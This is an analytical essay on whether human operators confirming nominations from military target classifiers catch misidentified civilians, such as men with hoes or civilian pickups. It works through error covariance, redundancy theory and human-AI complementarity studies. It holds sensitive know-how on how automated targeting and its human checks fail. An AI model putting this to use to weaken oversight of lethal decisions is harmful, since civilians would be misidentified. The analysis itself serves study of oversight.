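# Do human operators and target classifiers misidentify the same ambiguous objects?

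## What an operator is asked to confirm, and which objects are ambiguous

Some weapon systems use both a classifier and a human operator to identify targets. The classifier is a computer program that sorts what a camera or radar records into categories such as "truck" or "armed person" and reports the objects it classifies as targets. The operator reviews each report and confirms or rejects it before anyone fires. The classifier can search far more video than a crew could, and the operator is there to catch its mistakes. The operator will catch fewer of them if both tend to misidentify the same objects.

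Suppose a drone films a man in a field with something long over his shoulder. The classifier draws a box around him and labels him an armed person, with a score of 0.7. The operator has a few seconds to accept or reject the label. The object might be a rifle or a hoe, and on the screen it is a dark line a pixel or two wide.

### From sensor image to confirmation

Software processes the picture of the man in several steps before the operator sees it. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the usual order. The software first removes noise and steadies the frame. A detector then picks out regions that might hold something of interest. Finally, a classifier extracts features from each region, compares them with stored models of targets, and assigns a category. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook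 chapter on automatic target recognition, describes the same basic design, in which the program outputs each object's location, its categories and a probability estimate for them.

Someone must set the threshold score at which the program reports an object. Most of the programs that Ratches reviewed derived this threshold from a tolerated number of false alarms. Lowering it brings in more real targets, but also more objects that are not targets. When an object clears the threshold, the classifier reports it as a target, and this report is called a nomination. The classifier would nominate the man in the field to the operator at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. If he is a farmer, the report is a false nomination, which is the nomination of any object that is not a lawful target.

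The engineers' term "false alarm" differs slightly in meaning from "false nomination." *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a false alarm as a report that matches no target in the test's own list of true targets. If that list wrongly includes a farmer's pickup truck, a program that reports the truck is credited with a correct detection, even though the nomination is false.

The operator and the classifier work from different information. In an example from the same chapter, the classifier receives 14 bits per pixel (16,384 shades of grey) at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video (256 shades) at 30 frames a second with annotations drawn over it. Limited bandwidth may also cut off part of the classifier's report, so the operator may get the box and the label without the score. But the operator may know things that aren't in the image, such as which fields people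 work in at that hour. The operator uses this information to reject the nomination or confirm it, which means agreeing that the nominated object is a target. The catch rate is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects.

Confirmation can correct only false nominations, as when an operator recognises the hoe. It cannot catch a fighter whose score fell below the threshold, because he is not on the list that the operator checks. In some designs the operator could not look for him elsewhere in the scene either. Ratches describes drones that would save bandwidth by sending back only the parts of the scene that the program picked out. An operator with the full video may spot a missed fighter, but that is a separate search, which would go on in the same way without any nominations. The question therefore covers only non-targets that are mistaken for targets.

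Systems of this general kind are now widely used. The best known is the US military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many streams of data for commanders. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how the wider Maven programme trained its vision algorithms on large amounts of drone video, then ran them on live feeds to detect objects and targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the platform had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Stanley did not separate targets nominated by a classifier from those found through other intelligence, so the figure shows the pace of strikes but not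 how many classifier nominations operators confirmed.

The human step can be very short. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan in May 2026 that parts of the software can run automatically up to the point where an operator approves a target and the system links the sensor to the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval over a phone or tablet link. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September doubted that human approval is enough to keep such decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Other weapons, such as the drone described in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), have no approval step at which an operator could catch a misidentification.

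### Three kinds of ambiguous object

An object is ambiguous when its appearance to the sensor fits both a target and a non-target. Three kinds come up often in this subject: people partly out of view, civilians carrying tools, and civilian vehicles shaped like military ones. They are hard to identify for different reasons.

A partly hidden person is ambiguous because some of the body is out of view. When someone is behind a wall or hedge, the sensor may capture only the head and one shoulder and miss the hands, which might resolve the ambiguity. *Definitions and Performance Measures* includes a bush in front of the target and a target behind another target among the cases for which people who label test images need a rule before they start. Dust and smoke can hide part of an object or look like part of it. In thermal video, any part of a body or vehicle that is as warm as the ground behind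 it blends into the ground, even when nothing blocks the view.

Operators and classifiers both have to fill in detail the sensor did not capture from what they expect to see, and their expectations may differ. An operator who has followed a man for ten minutes knows that he came out of a farmhouse, but a classifier that treats each frame separately, as some do, lacks that information. Test scores are a poor measure of performance in these cases because the scoring rules may not count a miss when the target is mostly obscured or a person could not make it out by eye. A good detection rate under such rules applies to the more visible objects.

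A carried tool can be hard to identify even in full view, because it is small and thin. If each pixel covers five centimetres of ground, a rifle one metre long is a strip about twenty pixels by one, and so is a metre of hoe handle. At that resolution, shape can't distinguish them. The remaining cues are how the man holds the object and what he does with it, but people carry both hoes and rifles over the shoulder. Under Article 44 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a fighter who cannot otherwise distinguish himself from civilians keeps his status as a combatant only if he carries his arms openly in an engagement and while visible to the enemy beforehand. A visible weapon may therefore be the only outward sign that he is a combatant. But a shepherd or a night watchman may also own a gun, so the operator and the classifier can both identify the object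 correctly and still be wrong about the man. Ratches counted identifying intent among the hardest tasks that soldiers wanted from these systems.

Vehicles, unlike thin tools, may fill plenty of pixels, but lawful targets and civilian vehicles can have the same shape. Armed groups bolt guns onto commercial pickup trucks, so the textbook chapter lists these "technicals", and commercial vehicles generally, among possible targets. In the infrared scenes that Ratches printed to show how hard the task is, the targets were a sedan, a pickup truck, a van and some SUVs. A classifier could label every one of those correctly without establishing whether a soldier may lawfully attack it. When a gun is mounted on the truck bed, telling the truck from a civilian one still depends on seeing the gun, but when the only difference is who sits inside, the image doesn't contain that information, and a sharper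 camera or a better-trained operator would not help.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, as quoted in Every Casualty's *Victim status*, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, an omission that the law professor Geoffrey Corn criticised in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, so an operator who is only fairly sure has no numerical threshold to apply.

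### What the multiplication assumes

The case for confirmation often rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Say the classifier wrongly nominates 10% of the non-targets it examines, and the operator, shown non-targets, wrongly accepts 10% of them. Then

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

and only 1% of non-targets get past both. Of 1,000 civilians and civilian vehicles, the classifier nominates 100, the operator rejects 90 of those, and 10 remain. Two mediocre judges in a row seem to make one very good one.

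The step from 100 to 10 assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that the operator is equally likely to misjudge a non-target whether or not the classifier did. The operator's 10% is a rate over non-targets in general, but the calculation applies it to the 100 that the classifier got wrong. If the operator would misjudge 100 of the 1,000 objects, independence means that 10 of them, the number expected by chance, are among the classifier's 100.

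The two error rates don't guarantee that. The operator's 100 errors could be on exactly the same objects as the classifier's. The operator would then confirm every false nomination, and the joint error rate (the share of non-targets that both judges take for targets) would be 10%. If the two sets of errors had no object in common, the operator would catch every false nomination. An overlap of 40 objects gives a joint error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 60%. All three cases are consistent with error rates of 10% each. The difference between the true joint error rate and the product of the separate rates is the covariance of the two errors, which can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

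There is reason to suspect that the overlap is larger than chance, because the non-targets that reach the operator are the ones that look like targets by the classifier's measure. If that measure has much in common with human sight, the operator gets the non-targets that are hardest for people to recognize, and a stricter threshold would leave fewer but harder ones. If the classifier relies on cues that people ignore, such as a texture or a patch of heat, its false nominations may look absurd to a person, and operators could catch more than 90% of them. Both may well happen, with operators rejecting the warm rocks but confirming the man with the hoe. People describe this pattern when they say that confirmation removes the easy errors and leaves the dangerous ones, a claim that could be tested by measuring the rates and could be false.

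The 10% figures are less reliable than they look. Ratches points out that a change in the target's condition, location or background can change the program's classification, so an error rate applies only to the images used to measure it. False alarm rates seem especially sensitive to such changes. When testers replaced real infrared scenes with synthetic ones, the programs detected targets about as often, but their false alarm rate was very different, probably because the artificial backgrounds contained different things to mistake for a target. An operator's error rate on one set of images therefore should not be multiplied by a classifier's error rate on another.

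### Three routes to a joint error

An operator and a classifier can make the same mistake without influencing each other. If a hoe appears as a strip of twenty pixels, both have little detail to work from, and a person who had never seen the classifier's label might still say "rifle". This is shared difficulty, meaning that the same objects are hard for both. It shows up in blind judgements, where people identify objects without seeing the classifier's answer.

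The machine's answer can also cause the operator's error. The operator sees the label "armed person" before forming a view, so the task shifts from identifying the object to finding a reason to disagree with the label. Researchers call excessive deference to the machine automation bias. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account that draws on real technology, describes an analyst who has three minutes to confirm or reject a program's rating of a man as an enemy fighter. The analyst runs short of time after reading part of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms. The account illustrates the mechanism but, as fiction, is not evidence of how often this happens. The machine's influence can also produce joint errors on unambiguous objects that the same analyst would have judged correctly alone. This influence is a feature of aided judgement, in which someone identifies an object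 after or while seeing the machine's answer.

Operators and classifiers can also agree because they rely on the same records. In the Airwars story, the case against the man starts from a phone registration and an automatic translation of a text message in a dialect that the analyst cannot read. The analyst checks the program's conclusion against material that the program has already used. If a database still wrongly lists a building as a barracks, both the classifier and the operator will repeat the mistake, and the operator's check will seem to confirm the classifier's result. The operator will not catch the error through good eyesight, or through distrust of the classifier if they still trust the database.

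Tests can also contain faulty records. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the "truth" used to score a program is more realistically expert opinion. Analysts examine the images, with location data from the ground when they can get it, and mark what they believe is there. If an analyst mistakes a hoe for a rifle, a classifier and an operator that make the same mistake are both scored as correct. Tests are therefore most likely to miss the errors that operators and classifiers share on ambiguous objects, unless the test designers placed the objects themselves and know what each one was.

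Each route has to be measured differently. Comparing a classifier with people who judge without seeing its output measures shared difficulty. Comparing the same people's judgements with and without that output measures the classifier's influence on them. Finding a faulty record requires checking it against a source that neither the people nor the classifier used. Battlefield reports seldom allow any of these measurements, and sometimes even whether there was an error is disputed. Shabibi, for example, describes a 2019 strike in Syria on a vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. A survivor says that he and his two companions were farm labourers, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

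## Theory: how often both judges err on the same object

A formula shows how much shared difficulty adds to the joint error rate. Engineers derived it in the 1980s while studying backup computer programs, and it applies with few changes to a classifier and an operator.

### The covariance formula

Suppose x is a non-target picked at random. TheKEY quantities are m(x), the probability that the classifier nominates x as a target, and h(x), the probability that an operator judging blind takes it for one. For a tractor parked in full view, both might be close to zero. For the man with the hoe, they might be 0.3 and 0.4. They are probabilities because an object looks different as the light, distance and angle change, and because an operator may judge the same picture differently on different days. A trained classifier usually gives the same answer for the same image, so for one exact image m(x)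 is 0 or 1, and the formula still holds.

The overall error rates are averages over the population of non-targets, in which common objects count for more than rare ones:

P(M) = E[m(x)] and P(H) = E[h(x)],

where M stands for "the classifier erred", H for "the operator erred" and E for the average.

Now assume that, for any given object, an error by the classifier makes an error by the operator neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It is a weaker assumption than the one behind the 10% × 10% calculation, because it allows both judges to do badly on the same objects. Both err on x with probability m(x) × h(x), so over the whole population

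P(both err) = E[m(x) × h(x)].

The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance:

P(both err) = P(M) × P(H) + cov(m(x), h(x)).

The covariance measures how much the two judges tend to have difficulty with the same objects. It is positive if objects with a high m(x) tend to have a high h(x), negative if they tend to have a low h(x), and zero if either judge is equally likely to err on every object.

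Dividing by P(M) gives the operator's error rate on the objects that the classifier got wrong:

P(H given M) = P(H) + cov(m(x), h(x)) / P(M).

The catch rate is one minus this quantity. Since P(M) is in the denominator, a given covariance lowers the catch rate more when the classifier rarely errs.

### From backup software to a person with a machine aid

In the early 1980s some engineers hoped to make flight-control software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The aircraft would run all the versions and follow the majority. Hardware engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, and the same calculation seemed reasonable for programs whose authors had never spoken to each other.

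Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that fails. For each input x they defined θ(x), the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write which would fail on x. Two versions from the same population of programmers have the same θ, so the covariance becomes a variance:

P(both fail) = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x)).

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

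The gap in the coin example is tiny, but it can be very large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, in which about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would reduce the failure probability by more than five orders of magnitude. Under their model, it fell by about two. Getting it below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

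John Knight and Nancy Leveson then tested whether real programs fail independently, in an experiment that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe in *Modeling software design diversity*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This made redundancy less valuable, but systems of three voting versions were still on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some did worse than the best single versions.

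A classifier and an operator come from different populations, so the version of the theory that fits them is Littlewood and Miller's (1989). In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, the two programs come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance again, which can be negative, so two versions can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in data from another, rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

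Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) extended the theory from programs to people in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They studied specialists who read breast X-rays using a program that marks suspicious features. Their model covers missed cancers, but they note that the same equations describe false alarms. If the reader and the program search the film separately, the covariance formula gives the probability that both miss a cancer.

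They doubted that readers would really work separately, since a reader can see the program's marks. So they also built a "sequential" model, in which the reader has one failure probability for films on which the program succeeded and another for films on which it failed. Confirmation needs only part of that model, because the operator has nothing to confirm unless the classifier nominates the object. Let h₁(x) be the probability that the operator confirms x after seeing the nomination. Then

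P(joint error) = E[m(x) × h₁(x)].

If the nomination has no influence, h₁(x) equals h(x) and the covariance formula returns.

### Ten thousand civilian objects

An invented example shows how large the covariance term can be. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 civilian objects, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are ambiguous. It mistakes 1% of the easy objects and 30% of the ambiguous ones for targets. An operator judging all of them blind would mistake 2% of the easy objects and 40% of the ambiguous ones for targets. Within each group, all objects are equally hard and the two judges err independently.

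| | Easy | Ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| False nominations | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Blind operator's errors | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Joint errors | 1.8 | 120 | 121.8 |
| Catch rate | 98% | 60% | 69% |

The classifier errs on 3.9% of the objects and the operator on 5.8%. Multiplying these rates predicts 0.039 × 0.058 × 10,000, or about 23 joint errors. Counting group by group gives a different answer:

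9,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.8 joint errors on easy objects,

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 120 joint errors on ambiguous objects.

The true figure is about 122, and the covariance accounts for the extra 99.

The catch rate is 69%, below the 94% that the operator's 5.8% error rate on civilian objects would suggest. The operator is no worse at the job than before, but the classifier has changed the mix of objects that the operator sees. Ambiguous objects make up 10% of the population, 77% of the false nominations and 98.5% of the joint errors.

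These figures partly support the claim that confirmation removes the easy errors and leaves the dangerous ones. Nearly all the remaining errors are on ambiguous objects. But the operator also rejects 180 of the 300 false nominations of ambiguous objects, about twice as many as the 88 easy ones rejected. Confirmation in this example cuts the classifier's errors by more than two thirds, which is a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the multiplication predicted.

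The error correlation φ looks too small to cause such a gap. Under conditional independence, it is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no errors:

φ = 0.00992 / √(0.039 × 0.961 × 0.058 × 0.942) ≈ 0.22.

In the example, a correlation of 0.22, which many researchers would call weak, raises joint errors by a factor of 5.4. If each judge erred half the time, the same correlation would raise them from 25% of objects to about 30%, a factor of 1.2. The effect is larger in the example because the product of two small error rates is so small that even a modest covariance is large by comparison. A low φ in a test report is therefore not reassuring unless the report also gives the error rates.

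With the same two error rates, the operator and classifier could also make fewer joint errors than independence predicts. Suppose that 1,000 objects are hard only for the classifier, such as sheds heated by the sun, a different 1,000 are hard only for the operator, and all the percentages stay the same. The classifier still errs on 390 objects and the operator on 580, but they err together on only about 12, so the catch rate is 97%. Experiments are needed to show whether real operators and classifiers are closer to this case or to the one in the table.

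The catch rate can also be misleading when the classifier changes. If engineers cut its error rate on easy objects tenfold, to 0.1%, false nominations fall from 390 to 309, but joint errors fall only from 122 to 120. The catch rate therefore drops from 69% to 61%, even though the operator judges every object as before and slightly fewer civilians are misidentified by both. Strigini and colleagues, who used a model of this kind to predict field results from a trial, also found a similar pattern with illustrative figures for breast X-rays. A tenfold cut in the program's misses on easy films lowered the reader's miss rate on those films only from 14.3% to 14.0%, while the same cut on difficult films lowered the reader's miss rate on them from 60.5% to 42.1%. They concluded that designers may gain more by improving the machine where its output matters most to the reader than by improving its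 average performance.

### If the operator sees the nomination

The table assumes that the operator judges each object without seeing the classifier's label. If seeing the label "armed person" raised the operator's error rate on ambiguous objects from 40% to 60% and did not change the rate on easy objects, joint errors on ambiguous objects would rise to 300 × 0.60 = 180. The total would reach about 182, and the catch rate would fall to 53%. Seeing the label would cause about 60 of those joint errors.

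Influence can also help. Strigini and colleagues expected readers to change as they got to know the program, and thought some might grow complacent while others learned to spot its failures. An operator who knows this classifier often labels hoes as rifles might look harder at every long thin object. If that brought the operator's error rate on ambiguous nominations down to 20%, about 62 joint errors would remain.

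It is difficult to tell influence from shared difficulty by counting joint errors. Go back to an operator who judges blind, and suppose that the ambiguous objects are not all equally hard. On 500 of them the classifier errs 50% of the time and the operator 70%. On the other 500 each errs 10% of the time. The averages over the 1,000 are still 30% and 40%, but the joint errors are now

500 × 0.50 × 0.70 + 500 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 180.

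This is the same number the biased operator produced. An investigator who saw only the totals could not tell whether the label had swayed the operator or the ambiguous group contained a core of very hard objects. Strigini and colleagues warn that, in their own model, a reader who tends to fail when the program fails may be relying on it or may just be seeing the hardest films in the group. Sorting the objects more finely helps only if the investigator knows which features make them hard, so blind judgements are still needed.

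### When a shovel and a rifle give the same image

When a rifle and a shovel both appear as the same dark strip across a man's shoulder, no operator, however skilled, can tell from the image whether the classifier has misidentified the object. Strigini and colleagues count a wrong decision as a failure even if it was the best anyone could have made from a misleading film. Wrongly confirming that the strip is a rifle can be a failure of this kind.

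A likelihood ratio shows how little a second reading adds. It is the probability of the evidence if the man has a rifle, divided by its probability if he has a shovel. Suppose a rifle produces the dark strip in 90% of frames and a shovel in 30%. In the other frames the man's body hides the rifle, or the blade of the shovel shows, and neither reader reports a rifle. The likelihood ratio of the strip is

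0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

If one man in ten carries a rifle, the odds that a given man has one are 1 to 9. The strip multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance of a rifle.

The classifier nominates every strip. The operator looks at the same strip and says "rifle" with some probability q. This q is the same whichever object the man is holding, since the operator has only the strip to go on. For the nomination and the confirmation together, the likelihood ratio is

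(0.9 × q) / (0.3 × q) = 3.

The q cancels, so the chance of a rifle is still 25%. A commander who treated the two reports as independent would multiply 3 by 3 and put the chance at 50%, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect.

A rejection is just as uninformative here. If the operator says "not a rifle", the ratio is 0.9 × (1 − q) over 0.3 × (1 − q), which is again 3. An operator who rejects half of all strips spares half the men with shovels and half the men with rifles. That may be the right policy when a mistake would kill a civilian, but it doesn't involve telling a rifle from a shovel. An operator who sees the difference and one who rejects more of everything can have the same catch rate on civilians, so a test needs real targets as well.

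Identical images are the extreme case. When the images are only similar, a second reader may notice something that the classifier missed, so agreement is some evidence, though usually weaker than the multiplication implies. The limit also applies only to readers of the same image. If the operator keeps watching and the man starts to dig, the new frames have their own likelihood ratio, as does a view from another angle or what the operator knows about the area. The classifier's finer data might also separate two objects that look identical on the operator's screen, but the operator could not then check its answer by eye.

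### How correlation limits the gain from a second judge

Other researchers have asked more generally when a human and a machine together outperform either one alone (complementarity). Their results rest on different assumptions, some of which do not fit an operator who can only accept or reject.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) modelled two judges in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. Each judge has a numerical score for every possible label. The correct label tends to score higher than the others, and a judge's skill is the size of that gap relative to the random variation. The correlation between the two judges' scores is ρ, which differs from φ because φ describes errors rather than scores.

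For two equally skilled judges, their formula implies that the best combination of both sets of scores works like a single judge whose skill is greater by the factor

√(2 / (1 + ρ)).

The factor is 1.41 with no correlation, 1.20 at ρ = 0.4, and 1.08 at ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 1, a second judge adds nothing.

To estimate ρ, the researchers made 4,800 images by distorting 1,200 photographs of objects such as clocks, bears and trucks at four levels each. Each of 145 people sorted 200 of the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. People judged blind, so these correlations reflect shared difficulty rather than influence.

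Steyvers and colleagues used a stricter test of complementarity than usual, in which a mixed pair of one person and one classifier had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The mixed pair passed only when its two members were fairly close in accuracy, and they generally had to be closer when the correlation between them was higher. Even with no correlation, the mixed pair would not have been the best if one member were far less accurate than the other.

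A second judge is more useful when less correlated with the first, and this applies to confirmation too. The size of the gain doesn't carry over, because the model merges two sets of graded scores, while a veto combines two yes-or-no answers. In the same data, mixed pairs were right on 74.8% of the most distorted images when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, but on only 63.6% when it used labels alone. On the least distorted images, the drop was only from 93.3% to 89.5%. Confidence helped most on the worst images, which is a reason to doubt that a label alone is enough for ambiguous objects. However, identifying bears and clocks in distorted photographs is a different problem from telling fighters apart from civilians who resemble them.

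### Why only obvious errors come with a guarantee

Steyvers and colleagues could estimate the correlation because they had both judges' answers and the correct label for thousands of images. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) examines what a rule for combining two judges can guarantee without such data, which are often unavailable.

In their setting, each judge gives a probability that the object is a target, and each is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the objects a judge rates as 80% likely to be targets are targets. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. All mistakes count equally, so missing a fighter is as bad as labeling a civilian a target. They proved that any rule that does at least as well as the less accurate judge in every situation must in effect always follow the same judge, except when the other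 judge is completely certain.

The proof constructs situations in which the two judges confuse different things, and a small version shows how confirmation can go wrong. Among 55 people, 20 are fighters with rifles, 5 are men with hoes, and 30 are other people who aren't fighters. The classifier can't distinguish the fighters from the men with hoes, so it assigns all 25 an 80% probability of being fighters and nominates them, but it correctly dismisses the other 30. The operator recognises the hoes but can't distinguish the fighters from the other 30, so the operator assigns all 50 a probability of 40% and rejects them. Both judges are calibrated. Confirmation rejects everyone and misses all 20 fighters, whereas the classifier alone would have made 5 mistakes. If we add another 55 people for whom the judges' abilities are reversed, each judge alone makes 25 mistakes over all 110 people, and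 confirmation makes 40.

All 40 of those mistakes are missed fighters, and none is a joint error, so the theorem has less bearing on confirmation than its title suggests. Even without the theorem, it is clear that an operator who can only reject nominations cannot increase the number of civilians on the classifier's list. The theorem shows that confirmation may lose more in missed targets than it gains in spared civilians, if the two count equally. In targeting they probably shouldn't, and Peng and colleagues leave other ways of weighing mistakes as an open problem.

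The exception for certainty applies here too. An operator who rejects a nomination only when certain it is wrong, for example because the "armed person" is plainly a cow, can only improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main decision, much as tennis delegates line calls to a machine, and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. An ambiguous object by definition leaves the operator uncertain, so this guarantee does not cover it.

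A judge who is calibrated over all objects is right 95% of the time when 95% sure, but may be right much less often on the objects that another judge has singled out. The operator in the 10,000-object example correctly identifies 94% of civilian objects but only 69% of those that the classifier falsely nominates, and would be overconfident about the nominated objects if they trusted the 94% figure. Records of how both judges did on the same objects would correct this. They also lift the theorem's restriction, since a rule can then learn when to trust which judge.

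### When the two judges' errors offset each other

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, assumed partial knowledge instead. In their main model, a person and a machine each estimate a quantity, and each estimate contains the truth plus an error. The person knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and to the machine's estimates. They don't know how closely the machine's estimates follow the truth, only that the covariance between the two is above some minimum, δ. The person wants a way of using the machine that improves their accuracy for every machine that fits this description.

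If the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a method always exists. If they may be positively correlated, one that gives the machine's estimate positive weight exists only when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error),

where γ is the largest covariance that the two errors might have. For an accurate person that share is small, so even a little shared error removes the guarantee. The difficulty comes from not knowing the machine's quality. A person who knew exactly how both estimates related to the truth could gain from any machine whose output wasn't redundant, even if the errors were positively correlated.

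Byun and Wilder then checked which case real forecasts fall into, using OpenAI's 2025 language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried instructing the models to reason differently from people. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on the survey experiments. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

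Language models that predict events may share sources and assumptions with human forecasters in a way that image classifiers do not, so these correlations can't be used to estimate the correlation between an operator's errors and a classifier's. They do show that it is hard to deliberately produce errors that offset each other.

The result extends to yes-or-no decisions in which a wrong yes has its own penalty. That suits confirmation better than counting all mistakes equally, because the penalty can reflect how much worse it is to confirm a civilian than to miss a fighter. The rule can overturn either a yes or a no from the person, but only when the machine's estimate differs enough from what that judgement would predict to justify the change even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine.

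For an operator with a veto, the rule is useful as a safeguard only when it changes a yes to a no. An operator who took a man for a fighter might reconsider on learning that the classifier's score had barely cleared the threshold. To apply the rule, the operator would have to form a judgement before seeing the score, and then see it. A display that opens with a box and the words "armed person" prevents both. As the possible overlap between the two judges' errors grows, the rule overturns fewer of the operator's judgements, until it overturns none.

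## Comparisons of people and classifiers on the same ordinary pictures

Researchers have tested directly whether people and classifiers mislabel the same pictures, mostly using pictures of everyday things such as cats, chairs and cars. People and classifiers label the pictures separately, and the researchers compare their errors. The people don't see the classifier's labels, so its influence can't explain any overlap beyond chance.

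### Matching errors picture by picture

To measure how far two judges' errors overlap, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, counted the pictures on which both were right or both were wrong, and compared that count with what chance would produce. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

"Agreement" here means agreement in correctness. If the judges have accuracies p and q and err independently, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two judges who are each right on 80 pictures out of 100, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose that 12 of each judge's 20 errors are on the same pictures. Then both are wrong on 12 pictures and both are right on 72, so the observed agreement is 0.84 and

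κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A κ of 1 means the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means their errors overlap less than that.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ through hypothetical copying. When two judges are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. If each judge errs on a fraction e of the items, the second repeats an error of the first with probability κ + (1 − κ)e. In the example this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the second judge would repeat 12 of the first judge's 20 errors and get the other 8 items right.

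κ also equals φ when the accuracies are equal, and stays close to it when they are similar. In the earlier example of 10,000 civilian objects, κ is 0.21 and φ is 0.22.

### The results of 2020

Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The pictures were 160 silhouettes, 160 line drawings and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. Two other people labelled ordinary photographs. The researchers ran 16 standard neural networks on the same pictures, along with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. All 17 networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

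The table gives κ for three kinds of pair on the cue conflict pictures. ResNet-50 was a widely used network at the time. The last column uses the copying formula to convert each κ into the catch rate it would imply for two judges who each err on 10% of objects. Independent judges would have a catch rate of 90%.

| Pair | κ | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 84% |
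| Two people | 0.331 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 26% |

Networks agreed with each other more than people did on all three sets of altered pictures. The highest κ was 0.793, between two networks of quite different design on the line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that combining several such networks would help less than engineers might hope. On these figures, a person would check a network's answers far better than a second network would.

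However, unequal accuracy explains at least part of the low κ between people and networks, because κ cannot be high when two judges differ greatly in accuracy. On the cue conflict pictures, people named the shape correctly about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. Even if ResNet-50 had been wrong on every picture that a person got wrong, κ would have been only about 0.12, and the measured value is more than half of that. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) gives the same explanation for the low values. In its data, κ was about the same between networks (0.23 on average) as between monkeys (0.22).

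A better test of the human checker compares people and classifiers of similar accuracy. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as ship, truck and deer. Paid online workers had labelled about 82% of them correctly. Thirteen classifiers, trained on labels that similar workers gave to 40,000 other photographs, labelled between 84.5% and 90% correctly.

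Liu and colleagues reported how often at least one member of a pair was right, from which we can calculate how often one member was right when the other was wrong. One classifier was wrong on 15% of the photographs. A worker was right on 72% of the photographs it missed, compared with 82% of all photographs. The best machine partner was right on 49% of the photographs the first classifier missed, compared with 90% of all photographs. The worker was therefore the better checker despite being less accurate overall. Some of the workers' errors were probably careless slips, which would fall on easy and hard photographs alike. A more careful worker might therefore have been right more often but shared a larger proportion of their errors with the classifier.

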